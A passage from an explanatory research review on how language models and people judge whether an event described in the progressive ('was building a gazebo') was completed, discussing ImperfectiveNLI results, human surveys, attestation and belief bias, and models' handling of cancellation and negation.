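In 2025, Pruś and colleagues tested their explanation by describing the scenario that people had supposedly failed to imagine. They kept the question and the slider but extended each premise, for example to "I was boiling an egg, but my camping stove ran out of fuel". If people had said "Yes" because they couldn't picture the egg going unboiled, they should now change their minds. If they instead had a weak reading of the simple past, the interruption should make little difference.

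The analysis covered 44 phrases, with 48 to 51 answers for each. Phrases that would not take a natural interruption had been dropped, and two more were set aside for practice. No phrase shifted significantly towards "Yes". Almost half of the 20 accomplishments shifted towards "No", as did seven of the eight achievements. Of the ten activities, only *cook at home* shifted.

The shifts are good evidence that expectation had produced many of the earlier "Yes" answers. Answers for some accomplishments did not shift. For *write a novel*, few answers could change because most people had already said "No". Answers for *read a book* stayed divided even though the premise stated that the reader lost interest and never finished the last chapter. This is probably because people often say "I read a book for an afternoon", which treats reading a book as an activity. Answers for *walk up a mountain* also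 stayed divided when the premise stated that a sprained ankle kept the walker from the top.

Some of the interruptions were also less decisive than they were meant to be. In one, the speaker was peeling an orange, realised it was rotten and threw it away, but may have finished peeling it first. With about 50 answers per phrase and a strict significance threshold (p < 0.01, corrected for the number of tests), the study could also have missed moderate shifts. The results therefore don't show that an interruption has no effect on half of all accomplishments. It is safer to conclude that expectation explains a good part of the disagreement, and that people also differ about what some of these phrases mean.

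### Did the GPT models answer like people?

Pruś and colleagues compared both sets of human answers with a language model's answers. For the 2024 study they used GPT-3.5 because they could see the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No", although OpenAI had already superseded it with GPT-4. GPT-3.5's answers matched neither strict logic nor the participants' answers. Its response was mixed for only three phrases, while the participants were divided on far more. It favoured "No" for seven phrases, but the participants leaned towards "No" for only two of those. For *return home* and *reach the summit*, where the participants clearly said "No", it overwhelmingly favoured "Yes". These results are now of historical interest, and Pruś and colleagues did not generalise them to all language models.

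GPT-4 did much better at separating the classes, and adding the interruptions made the contrast almost complete (these averages are calculated here from the published results for each phrase):

| Kind of phrase | "Yes" without interruption | "Yes" with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | 85% | 96% |
| Accomplishments | 38% | 5% |
| Achievements | 8% | 0% |

GPT-4 was still a poor guide to what people would say about a particular phrase. It never said "Yes" to *build a house*, though people did not clearly prefer "No". For *boil a lobster*, its "Yes" answers fell from 79% to 0% when the premise added that the pot fell over, whereas people shifted towards "No" but remained mixed. Strangely, context that seemed to count against the inference sometimes made GPT-4 say "Yes" more often. It said "Yes" to *enjoy your company* 34% of the time with no context and 98% of the time when the premise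 added that the companion had said something hurtful. It never inferred "I read a book" from "I was reading a book" alone, but did so 85% of the time when the premise added that the last chapter went unread.

Pruś and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a language model's lack of experience in the physical world. That may be part of it, but the comparison also has a simpler problem. The human figures measure how much about 50 people disagreed, while GPT-4's 100 answers measure how consistently one system favoured an answer. One careful person asked 100 times would not reproduce a crowd's disagreements either. For most interrupted accomplishments, GPT-4 agreed with the theory more consistently than people did, so a poor match with human answers is not in itself evidence of poor inference.

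### Unfinished events in stories

In the story experiment by de Langis and colleagues, human readers tended to draw the opposite conclusion from the survey participants. After reading "Lena was running down the stairs", they mostly judged that she was not downstairs, but the models mostly did not make that judgment. When the story used "ran", people gave the expected answers 88% and 93% of the time, only slightly more often than the models.

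One reason people resisted completion here, when they so often accepted it for strawberries, may be that "Lena downstairs" has no tense. A reader can take it to describe the moment when Lena was running, when she was not yet downstairs. The survey asked whether "I ate a strawberry" was true, which allows the eating to have finished later. Stories also create expectations. As de Langis and colleagues explain, storytellers normally report a completed action in the simple past, so "was running down the stairs" can hint that something is about to happen.

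They tested that idea with stories that ended in a surprise. In one, Rob either "was washing" or "washed" the dishes, Alisha arranged some flowers, and several sentences later there was a loud noise. Earlier research had found that people are more likely to attribute the noise to Rob if he "was washing" the dishes, since he may still have been washing them when it happened. The models were also more likely to attribute it to him in that version, so the verb form did influence their answers. Most of them did so much less often than people, although the larger models came closer.

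In another task, the models completed a partial word, and a word from the earlier event was one possible answer. Psychologists use this task to estimate how active something is in a person's memory. The models gave the word from the event about a third less often when the question came at the end than when it came right after the event, and the difference between the two verb forms shrank. De Langis and colleagues caution that a model's attention mechanism is not the same as human working memory, so the causal questions are probably better evidence.

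### Verbs that change class with their objects

Some of the disagreement between speakers and theory reaches into ImperfectiveNLI's own verb lists. Ma and Miyao list *sweep*, *polish* and *measure* as telic, and *grow* and *cook* as atelic. None of these has a fixed class:

- *Sweep*: "She swept the floor" goes equally well with "for ten minutes" and "in ten minutes", so it has both an atelic and a telic reading.
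- *Polish*: A shoe gets shinier by degrees. It may be polished to some extent after one minute and fully polished after five.
- *Measure*: Measuring a window ends when you have the width. Measuring rainfall can go on for years.
- *Grow*: A plant that was growing grew, but a seedling that was growing into a tree may have died as a seedling.
- *Cook*: "He was cooking" entails "He cooked", while "He was cooking a stew" does not entail that he cooked one.

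*Cook* is particularly awkward because the telic list includes *boil* and *fry*. Classifying them differently is consistent only if the sentences with *boil* and *fry* name a particular thing to be boiled or fried, and the sentence with *cook* does not. Even then, people may assume an object. In the 2025 survey, *cook at home* was the only activity that shifted towards "No", when the stove stopped working. Pruś and colleagues suggest that the broken stove reminded people that there must have been a meal, which would now go unfinished.

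Four more verbs on Ma and Miyao's telic list (*mix*, *decorate*, *learn* and *dig*) appear in phrases that the experts in the 2024 survey disagreed about. *Mix* can mean stir, which has no endpoint, or combine, which has one. Most ordinary speakers said that "I was mixing the ingredients" implies "I mixed the ingredients", but ImperfectiveNLI marks a model wrong for answering "True" to a similar item.

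Relabelling such items would still leave the worst scores low. Llama-3.1-8B answered "True" to 98 of the 100 telic items when the outcome was open. Even if as many as 20 of the 100 deserved that label, at least 78 of its answers would still be wrong by the theory's standard.

### "People do it too"

People use expectations to answer these questions, so perhaps a model shouldn't be faulted for doing the same. The surveys partly support this view. If a model concludes "The carpenter built a gazebo", that is weak evidence that it doesn't understand English as people do, because many people would probably draw the same conclusion from a similar phrase.

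But the people and the models had different instructions. The survey asked people what was "necessarily" true, but it also told them to use their best judgment and did not forbid using what they knew about eggs and strawberries. Ma and Miyao's prompt did forbid using such knowledge, and it offered "Unknown", which is the right answer about the gazebo under those rules. We do not know how often people would give that answer, since nobody has tried the strict logician prompt on them. They might do badly, but their mistakes would still be mistakes. For example, if a maintenance log records that a mechanic was replacing the brakes at five o'clock, an inspector who signs the car off as repaired has made a mistake, even if the assumption is natural.

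It helps to judge each answer by both strict entailment and ordinary understanding, meaning what a sensible reader would take from the text using general knowledge.

| Premise and answer | Strict entailment | Ordinary understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. "True", he built it. | Error | Defensible |
| He was building it, but a storm destroyed the frame. "True", he built it. | Error | Error |
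| The athletes were running. "Unknown" whether they ran. | Error | Error |
| She was sweeping the floor. "True", she swept it. | Depends on the reading of *sweep* | Usually correct |

Of the three clear errors, only over-completion with an open outcome can be excused by appeal to ordinary understanding, and then only partly. People's answers varied with the phrase, as they mostly accepted that the strawberry was eaten but mostly refused to accept that the novel was written. Six of the seven models in the main experiment answered "True" to nearly all the open telic items, which is hard to explain as humanlike judgment about which projects tend to succeed. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different sentences and ImperfectiveNLI pairs its subjects with tasks that suit them. Asking people to answer the same 400 items under both strict and ordinary instructions would show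 how much of the models' over-completion people share.

The excuse doesn't work for the ruined gazebo. It is sensible to rely on expectation when the text leaves the outcome open, but the 2025 survey found that many people stop doing so once the text mentions an interruption. Some still answered "Yes", but mainly for phrases such as *read a book*, which can be true of someone who didn't finish. It is hard to find a sense in which someone left with a wrecked frame "built a gazebo". Semanticists can argue over whether the label should be "False" or "Unknown", but it shouldn't be "True".

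Human judgments don't justify over-rejection either. People agreed almost unanimously that "someone was listening to music" implies "someone listened to music", and interruptions barely changed their answers about activities. A model that becomes cautious enough to reject the inference from "the athletes were running" to "the athletes ran" departs from both the theory and ordinary speakers' judgments.

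## Which shortcut produces the wrong answers?

People who hear "I was eating a strawberry" and conclude that the speaker ate it seem mostly to be thinking of how such actions usually end. A language model could give the same answer for reasons that have nothing to do with strawberries. There are at least five candidates:

- The model may match words. "The carpenter built a gazebo" repeats nearly everything in "The carpenter was building a gazebo", and a model could take the match as a sign of entailment.
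- It may expect people to reach their goals, which is what Ma and Miyao mean by teleological bias.
- It may remember the hypothesis as a fact from its training text, and affirm it whatever the premise happens to be.
- It may go by which wording is commoner. *Run* is a commoner word than *sprint*, and sprinting entails running, so a rule of affirming the commoner wording gives the right label surprisingly often.
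- It may simply lean towards "True".

Only two of these shortcuts, the expectation of success and the remembered fact, are beliefs about the world. Word matching involves no assumption about whether carpenters finish their work, so if it turned out to be the cause, blaming the errors on strong priors about how projects end would be misleading.

Six of Ma and Miyao's seven models answered "True" to nearly every open item, which fits word matching and an expectation of success equally well. Word matching is the simpler explanation because one shortcut explains the answers for both telic and atelic verbs.

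When the premise included a cancellation clause, the same six models answered "True" less often, between 46% and 75% of the time. So they can't be only matching words or answering "True" to everything. Either habit could still be strong, though, if the cancellation clause overrides it some of the time.

In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen diagnosed word-matching heuristics in inference systems in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which Ma and Miyao cite. A system that only counts shared words will conclude from "The dog chased the cat" that the cat chased the dog. The rule that Ma and Miyao suspect, "If Subject was V-ing, then Subject V-ed", is narrower because it keeps the subject and object in place. A model following it would avoid that mistake but would still conclude that anyone who was building a gazebo built it. ImperfectiveNLI has no hypotheses with scrambled word order, so it cannot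 show which of the two rules a model follows, if either.

### Do some goals mislead models more than others?

If beliefs about goals produce the errors, some goals should mislead models more than others, whereas a model that only matches words should treat *build* and *cross* alike. Ma and Miyao sorted their 100 telic verbs into four classes by the kind of result and published each model's scores for each class. The table gives averages over the seven models. The TBR_C figures and the 30% for consumption were calculated for this report from the published scores.

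| Kind of result | Verbs | TBR_C, strict logician prompt | TBR_C, step-by-step prompt | Accuracy on cancelled items (group A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of state (*repair*, *melt*) | 44 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 21% |
| Consumption (*eat*, *burn*) | 9 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 30% |
| Creation (*build*, *knit*) | 39 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 18% |
| Motion to a goal (*cross*, *climb*) | 8 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 46% |

Ma and Miyao read their results as a "creation penalty", suggesting that an object coming into being influences a model's predictions more than a change of place does. On the open items, however, change-of-state verbs rather than creation verbs had the highest rate of over-completion, and the three largest averages are within 0.03 of one another.

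The models seem to do better on motion verbs than on creation verbs, but the difference is only about four answers. Seven models each answered eight motion-verb items, and nine of the 56 answers were something other than "True". At the rate for creation verbs, we would expect five or six. Qwen2.5-7B alone gave five of the nine.

Qwen2.5-7B is also the only model of the seven whose answers had much room to vary, since the others answered "True" to nearly everything. It affirmed 57% of the change-of-state items and 49% of the creation items, which is the reverse of a creation penalty. The order of the classes also changed when Ma and Miyao asked for step-by-step reasoning, with motion going from the lowest rate to the second highest. A settled belief that some kinds of project succeed more often than others should produce a more stable order.

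The cancelled items show a much larger difference, with 46% accuracy for motion and 18% for creation. This is the best evidence in the study that the kind of goal matters, but the cancellation clauses may also differ in how plainly they rule out the result. "She was crossing the river but turned back halfway" leaves no doubt that she didn't get across, while "a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on" requires the reader to infer that the gazebo was never finished. If the motion items tend to have blunter clauses, models would do better on them even without a particular bias about creation. Ma and Miyao do not report matching the clauses for bluntness, so human ratings of the clauses would be useful.

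Accuracy in this group also measures over-completion imperfectly. The correct label is "False", so a model that answers "Unknown" is marked wrong even though it hasn't affirmed completion. The published breakdown doesn't give the share of "True" answers on cancelled items for each class, so some of the creation penalty could come from "Unknown" answers.

The verb classes are also too loosely drawn to support an explanation that depends on objects coming into existence. The creation verbs include *count*, *measure*, *harvest*, *upload* and *pick*, but picking apples does not clearly bring anything into existence. The motion verbs include *locate*, which need not involve any movement.

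Ma and Miyao report that the differences are statistically significant. Their analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between group averages, gives a main effect of verb class (F(3,18) = 6.98, p < 0.01) and an interaction between class and group (F(3,18) = 3.88, p < 0.05). The interaction means that the class differences vary between cancelled and open items, which fits the table. But the 18 in those formulas comes from the seven models. The test compares class averages across models, so it bears on whether other models would show the same pattern on these verbs. It does not show whether eight other motion verbs would produce that pattern, which is the bigger concern with so few verbs.

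GPT-4's answers in the experiment by Pruś and colleagues also fit badly with a creation penalty, since it treated the event involving the strawberry as finished but never those involving the house, the novel or the circle. Different models may have different weaknesses, though.

A goal expectation should track how likely the goal is to be reached, and the four classes are a poor stand-in for that. The creation class includes both printing a page and inventing a machine. Ma and Miyao acknowledge the problem in their limitations, noting that building a house takes months and can be interrupted, while drawing a circle takes seconds. Their data do not separate long, interruptible events from quick ones.

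### Where might an expectation of success come from?

Ma and Miyao suggest that training text over-represents finished projects because of reporting bias, an idea they take from Gordon and Van Durme (2013). Reporting bias means that people don't write about events in proportion to how often the events happen.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. After reading "The carpenter was building a gazebo", a model would predict best from how stories continue after similar sentences. Writers who only want to report a finished gazebo can use "built". Writers often choose "was building" because something is about to happen during the work, as in "was building a gazebo when the storm hit". It is quite possible that most carpenters in the training text finish their gazebos, but that most of those described with "was building" do not. Ma and Miyao counted neither group, so reporting bias remains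 a proposed cause of an expectation that their results for the verb classes don't clearly show.

### Memory and word frequency

The best demonstration that inference errors can come from remembered facts used older models. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three large models, Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. Its main dataset had 1,784 test items, half of them entailments. The premise and hypothesis of each item mention the same two things and differ only in the relation they state between those things, for example "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice". Every prompt began with four worked examples, because the models did much worse without them.

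First the researchers showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as *attested*, meaning that the model probably remembered something like it from training. They then replaced the relation in each premise with a random one of a suitable type. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Living in Texas doesn't make anyone a politician, so the correct answer was now that the premise does not entail the hypothesis. (A manual check found that about one in ten of the altered premises did entail it by accident.)

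GPT-3.5 wrongly affirmed entailment for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses, meaning those it had memorized, and 18.8% of the others. If it had relied only on the premise, the two rates should have been about the same. McKenna and colleagues call this tendency to affirm memorized hypotheses attestation bias, and all three models had it to a similar degree.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. The two figures fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, so the model gave slightly fewer affirmative answers overall, but memory affected its answers as much as before.

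The models relied partly on names to retrieve these memories. The researchers swapped the original names for other real ones, producing sentences such as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". The swap does not change which entailments are valid, yet GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid entailments with the original names, 55.3% with well-known replacements and 66.5% with obscure ones. Training on more text about a name seems to interfere with reasoning about it in a new context.

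To measure how much memorization hurts accuracy, McKenna and colleagues divided the original items by whether relying on memory would give the right label. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and every model has memorized that Google owns YouTube, so a model can label this pair correctly without reasoning. If the sentences are swapped, the model has still memorized the hypothesis, now "Google bought YouTube", but the entailment fails because one can own a company without having bought it. The scores in the last two rows of the table range from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect separation of valid and invalid items.

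| Measure | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "Entailment" answers, attested against unattested hypotheses | 1.9 times as likely | 2.2 times | 2.0 times |
| False "Entailment" answers, hypothesis worded more commonly than premise against less commonly | 1.6 times as likely | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Score where memory points to the right label | 65.5 | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| Score where memory points to the wrong label | 8.1 | 10.8 | 31.5 |

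GPT-3.5 appeared to reason well on one part of the dataset but was close to guessing on the other. In a smaller check, GPT-4's F1 score beat a random baseline by 14.8 points where memory was helpful and by 5.6 where it was misleading. The researchers trace the bias to next-word prediction because LLaMA and PaLM had received no other training. The result at least shows that later training isn't needed to produce the bias.

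The second row of the table concerns word frequency. McKenna and colleagues used Google's word counts from printed books to estimate how common the wording of each premise and hypothesis was, ignoring names. They discarded the third of the items in which the two were about equally common. They kept the random premises and replaced every name with a placeholder such as "location X", so that the models could not answer from memory. All three models then wrongly affirmed entailment more often when the hypothesis had the more common wording.

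Blocking memory made the frequency effect stronger. The models apparently relied more on frequency when they couldn't use memory, so a set of errors may come from more than one shortcut.

Memory is an unlikely explanation for the wrong answers about the gazebo, because "The carpenter built a gazebo" is about an unknown carpenter and isn't a fact that anyone could look up. The sentence is much more like the items with placeholders, where the models recognised very few hypotheses. The missing check is simply to show the models the hypotheses without their premises.

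Word frequency, as McKenna and colleagues measured it, gives no prediction for the gazebo example, because they reduced each verb to its dictionary form before counting and so treated "was building" and "built" as the same word. A cruder measure could count the forms separately. "Built" is probably more common than "was building", but "ran" is probably more common than "was running" too, so this measure would predict "True" in both groups, just as word matching does. Unlike word matching, it also predicts that over-completion should rise with each verb's ratio of simple past to progressive. Anybody with the item-level answers and counts of each verb form could check that.

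### Are models drawn to believable conclusions?

Memory of particular facts is a narrow kind of prior. Psychologists have long studied a broader one called belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. They usually test it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about how categories overlap. "All dogs need food; all spaniels need food; therefore all spaniels are dogs" is invalid, though its conclusion is true. This looks rather like the gazebo problem, where the conclusion is also believable but the premises don't support it.

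The most informative recent study is by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They assembled 1,280 syllogisms that covered all 64 combinations of premises, half with true conclusions ("Some dogs are canines") and half with false ones ("Some dogs are cats"). Ten open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judged a held-out portion of them valid or invalid. The researchers then calculated a content effect:

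content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, believable − accuracy on valid, unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid, unbelievable − accuracy on invalid, believable)]

It is 0 if believability makes no difference and 1 if believability decides every answer. Qwen2.5-7B, which is also one of Ma and Miyao's models, had the largest effect when it answered immediately:

½ × [(1.00 − 0.29) + (0.93 − 0.81)] ≈ 0.42

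All ten models showed an effect of at least 0.06 in that setting. For most of them, it shrank considerably when they reasoned step by step first. Qwen2.5-7B's effect fell to 0.15, and the others ended between roughly 0 and 0.10. Four of the ten were Qwen3 models, which their developer trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-14B's effect fell from 0.21 to below 0.02, while Qwen3-32B's stayed at 0.06.

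In syllogisms, belief bias mostly produces wrongful rejections, whereas over-completion, the error in the gazebo example, is a wrongful acceptance. Across the ten models without step-by-step reasoning, an unbelievable conclusion raised the average rate of wrongful rejection of valid syllogisms from 2% to 36%, while a believable conclusion raised wrongful acceptance of invalid ones only from 7% to 20% (averages calculated for this report).

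Bertolazzi and colleagues tested three models that also appear in Ma and Miyao's size series, so we can compare the two sets of results. The syllogism figures are error rates (100% minus the published accuracy), again for immediate answers.

| Qwen2.5 size | Affirmed an unfinished event (TBR_C) | Accepted an invalid, believable syllogism | Rejected a valid, unbelievable syllogism |
|---|---|---|---|
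| 7B | 53% | 19% | 71% |
| 14B | 61% | 13% | 68% |
| 32B | 9% | 33% | 39% |

If a general tendency to accept believable conclusions caused both over-completion and the acceptance of invalid syllogisms, the same model should make both errors most often. Instead, the 32B model accepted the most invalid syllogisms but rarely inferred that an unfinished event had been completed, and the 14B model showed the opposite pattern. This evidence is limited because it comes from three models in one family and the syllogism task had no "Unknown" option, but it counts against treating over-completion as a form of belief bias.

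The table is also evidence against a general bias towards answering "True", at least for the two smaller models, because they rejected about 70% of the valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on Llama-3.1 or the other models that answered "True" to almost all items like the gazebo example.

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, also found belief bias to be common, though they measured it less cleanly. They tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, and 12 did better when logic and believability agreed. The advantage averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 points for the best reasoners and 46.9 in the worst case. Half of the syllogisms used made-up nouns ("All blargs are zimons"), and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. A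 sentence about blargs doesn't contradict what we know about the world, as "whales walk" does, so including these items makes the results a less clear measure of belief bias.

Newer models also make related errors. *DERELAB* (2026) examined how models revise their beliefs when given contrary evidence, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5.1 had a much larger bias when it reasoned from defaults, which hold unless something intervenes, than when it reasoned about inherited properties (0.94 against 0.25). "Carpenters finish their gazebos" is such a default, so this result may be more relevant to unfinished and cancelled events than the syllogism results are. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

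Reasoning models can also err by following formal logic too closely. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compared models on 200 inferences, including some that formal logic permits but ordinary people reject. One example has the premise that two and two don't make five and the conclusion that if they do, a blue car is outside. The inference is valid because in classical logic a conditional with a false first half is true, and the reasoning models almost always accepted inferences of this form. They were close to perfect where formal logic and everyday judgment agreed. Instructing them to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense moved their answers only part of the way towards everyday ones. The study compared patterns of inference rather than believable and unbelievable conclusions, so it didn't test belief bias. It does suggest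 that these models often follow a textbook rule when it conflicts with everyday expectation.

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that belief bias has a cause similar to reporting bias. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, so a model seldom sees valid reasoning from false ones and may learn to associate validity with plausibility. They have not tested this either.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

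The existing items cannot separate the shortcuts because they mostly favour the same answers on those items. The table below gives four possible items on which the shortcuts would favour different answers. The correct label is "Unknown" in every row, and the last three columns give the answer each shortcut would favour if it worked alone.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Word matching | Expecting success | Leaning towards "True" |
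|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The job got done. | Not "True" | "True" | "True" |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter failed to build a gazebo. | "True" | "False" | "True" |
| The carpenter was admiring a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | Probably "True" | "Unknown" | "True" |
| The toddler was building a gazebo. | The toddler built a gazebo. | "True" | Not "True" | "True" |

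"The job got done" shares almost no words with the premise. "The gazebo was finished" would be a smaller change, since it drops the verb but keeps the noun. If a model stops answering "True" as the overlap shrinks, that is evidence for word matching. The test needs a control because paraphrases are harder in general. A model should still accept "The athletes got some exercise" after "The athletes were running on the track". If it rejects that too, the problem is the rewording itself.

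By contrast, the hypothesis "The carpenter failed to build a gazebo" denies success while reusing almost all of the premise's words. The premise about the admiring carpenter adapts the random premises used by McKenna and colleagues. This carpenter has no building work to finish, so a model that still answers "True" must be relying on shared words or favouring "True" in general.

Made-up verbs would also help, much as Poddar and colleagues used made-up nouns. Suppose the premise is "The gardener was daxing the hedge" and the hypothesis is "The gardener daxed the hedge". Without a definition, the correct label is "Unknown". The model can't rely on memory or word frequency and has little reason to expect success, so an answer of "True" would probably come from the form of the sentence. The experimenter can then define the verb. If daxing a hedge means trimming every side of it, the label remains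 "Unknown". If it means sitting beside the hedge, the label becomes "True". The premise and hypothesis are identical in both versions, so a model that gets both right must be using the kind of event the verb describes.

The toddler example is meant to vary the likelihood of success. A better pair would change even less, such as a swimmer who was crossing a pool and a swimmer who was crossing an ocean, where the grammar, the verb and the correct label are the same. People would first rate how likely each swimmer was to get across, so that the test didn't depend on the researchers' own hunches. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an existing scoring method for syllogisms, in which the organisers of a recent competition sorted items by validity and plausibility, and lowered a system's accuracy score more the larger its content effect.

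The experiment should also record the probability of "True", because a model that answers "True" 98% of the time might give the same label for the pool and the ocean even if a prior affects its answers. If the probability is the same for both, the model's sense of what usually happens is not producing its answers. If it drops sharply for the ocean, a prior is influencing the answers, and the size of the drop roughly indicates how strong that prior is. This test would not detect a blanket assumption that everybody always succeeds, but such an assumption would be hard to distinguish from the rule that whoever was V-ing V-ed.

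## Do models ignore text that says the outcome did not happen?

Negation override occurs when a model affirms an outcome that the text denies or cancels. Ma and Miyao looked for it in group A of ImperfectiveNLI, which contains telic events with a cancellation clause. The expected label for this group is "False".

These are the scores with the strict logician prompt, beside those for group B, the interrupted activities, where the correct label is "True":

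| Model | Accuracy on A (cancelled gazebos) | Accuracy on B (interrupted runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.03 | 0.96 |

No model gave the expected label even half the time. But accuracy counts "Unknown" as wrong too, so Ma and Miyao also report TBR_A, the share of "True" answers on cancelled items. The averages over the seven models, calculated here from the published scores, show what the cancellation clause changed:

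| Premise | "True" | "False" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open outcome (group C) | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Cancelled outcome (group A) | 54% | 23% | 23% |

So the models did not ignore the clause about the storm. Adding it cut their "True" answers by about two-fifths, a large effect for a single clause, but they still answered "True" for more than half of the cancelled events.

Accuracy alone hides some of that effect. Gemma-2-9B scored only 0.03, but the clause still changed its answers. No model's TBR_A was above 0.75, so Gemma must have answered "Unknown" to at least 22 of the 100 cancelled items, compared with only 6 of the open ones. DeepSeek went from none to at least 21. The clause made both models less likely to answer that the event was completed, but it didn't lead them to answer that it wasn't.

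Interruptions also had much less effect on activities. The average share of "True" answers fell from 99% to 93% when something such as hail interrupted the athletes, but from 91% to 54% for the gazebo items. Answering "True" less often whenever the word "but" appeared would not produce that difference. The models were responding either to the kind of event or to what the interrupting clause describes. The test can't separate these two explanations, because hail stops a run without undoing it, whereas the storm wrecks the thing being built.

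### The exception

Qwen2.5-7B did best of the seven models on open outcomes, with a TBR_C of 0.53. Adding the cancellation clause did not reduce its "True" answers, as its TBR_A was 0.55, which was only average for the seven.

The clause did affect Qwen's other answers. "False" rose from 0 to 20 items out of 100, and "Unknown" fell from 47 to about 25. The clause may have changed the answer only on items that Qwen had marked "Unknown" without it, but confirming this would require the answers to individual items. Either way, the ability to withhold judgment when the text leaves the outcome open seems separate from the ability to change an answer when the text states the outcome.

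The two largest Qwen2.5 models did better on group A than the smaller ones, though none did well. Accuracy was 0.21 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.20 at 7 billion, 0.24 at 14 billion, 0.53 at 32 billion and 0.43 at 72 billion. Ma and Miyao don't give TBR_A for the size series, so we know only that the 32B model affirmed at most 47 of the cancelled events. The true number may be far lower, because this model answered "Unknown" to 91 of the 100 open items and may well have done the same for many of the cancelled ones.

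### Is "False" the right answer?

Suppose the carpenter clears away the wreckage, starts again the next week and finishes a gazebo. The premise about the storm is still true, and so is the hypothesis that he built a gazebo. The premise therefore does not contradict the hypothesis under the counterexample test, and the label should be "Unknown".

Ma and Miyao's label is correct if the hypothesis is about the same attempt as the premise. Designers of entailment tests usually assume that it is, and most readers would too. But the strict logician prompt doesn't include this assumption, and it forbids common-sense ones. The model must answer "Unknown" if the hypothesis might be true but the premise doesn't explicitly guarantee it, and the rebuilt gazebo fits that description well. A model could therefore be marked wrong for following the instructions exactly.

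Neither reading makes "True" correct, so TBR_A is the better measure of override. The average failure rate is 54% by TBR_A and 77% by accuracy.

The wording of the cancellation also matters. In an earlier version of the paper's example, the carpenter was building a gazebo "but a storm destroyed it". A reader could conceivably take "it" to mean a finished gazebo. In the later version, the storm destroys the frame before the roof is on, which rules out that reading.

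### A cancellation need not contain a negation

According to the abstract of the paper's first version, models often override "explicit textual negation". The later abstract refers to cancellation instead, which is more accurate. The sentence "A storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on" contains no "not", "never" or "no", so the reader has to infer that the carpenter didn't build the gazebo.

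A model that gets the storm item wrong may therefore have given the clause too little weight, or it may have registered the storm but failed to infer that the gazebo was never finished. It may also have made that inference and still answered according to how such projects usually end. Only this last error would clearly show a prior overriding the text.

Ma and Miyao favour an explanation of that last kind, which they call semantic priming. They hypothesise that "carpenter" and "building" together activate the idea of a finished result so strongly that the later clause cannot overcome it, but they do not measure this effect. If they are right, the clause should be more effective with a less suitable subject, such as a toddler. A simpler rule, that anyone who was V-ing V-ed, could also lead a model to disregard the clause.

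Override isn't inevitable, since GPT-4 rarely affirmed the interrupted accomplishments in the 2025 experiment by Pruś and colleagues.

### Does "not" change the answer?

Models' trouble with storms may be part of a wider problem with the word "not". *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), an early study, tested language models on several entailment sets in which negation determines the label, and the models generally scored below the baseline. Larger models did hardly any better, and some did worse, even when the prompt stated that the task required reasoning about negation. But earlier work had found that models given no worked examples scored close to chance on ordinary entailment too, so these low scores don't isolate the effect of negation.

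The form of the task also mattered. *ScoNe* (2023) found that OpenAI's InstructGPT models failed badly on entailment items with negation but succeeded when given similar content as a short narrative. The models therefore can't ignore "not" entirely.

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, made a cleaner comparison by taking premises from two existing entailment sets and writing each hypothesis with and without a negated verb. For a premise about the film *Quay* opening at a cinema in New York, the two hypotheses are "Quay premiered in LA" and "Quay didn't premiere in LA". They removed the neutral items, so exactly one hypothesis in each pair follows from the premise. This gave 2,600 English pairs about facts from Wikipedia (NoFEVER) and 6,261 about captions of everyday photographs (NoSNLI). They also translated both sets into Czech, German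 and Ukrainian.

Nine open-weight models answered "True" or "False" to each hypothesis separately. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues' preprint of the study, *Negation* (2025), reports how often each model gave opposite answers to the two hypotheses in a pair, as it always should. These are the English results:

| Model | Opposite answers, Wikipedia facts | Opposite answers, photo captions |
|---|---|---|
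| Llama 3, 3B | 74% | 81% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 89% | 87% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 65% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 90% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 93% | 81% |
| Mistral, 12B | 88% | 87% |
| Mistral, 22B | 91% | 67% |
| Mistral, 123B | 91% | 81% |

(Opposite answers can both be wrong, so this is a measure of whether the negation had an effect and not of accuracy.)

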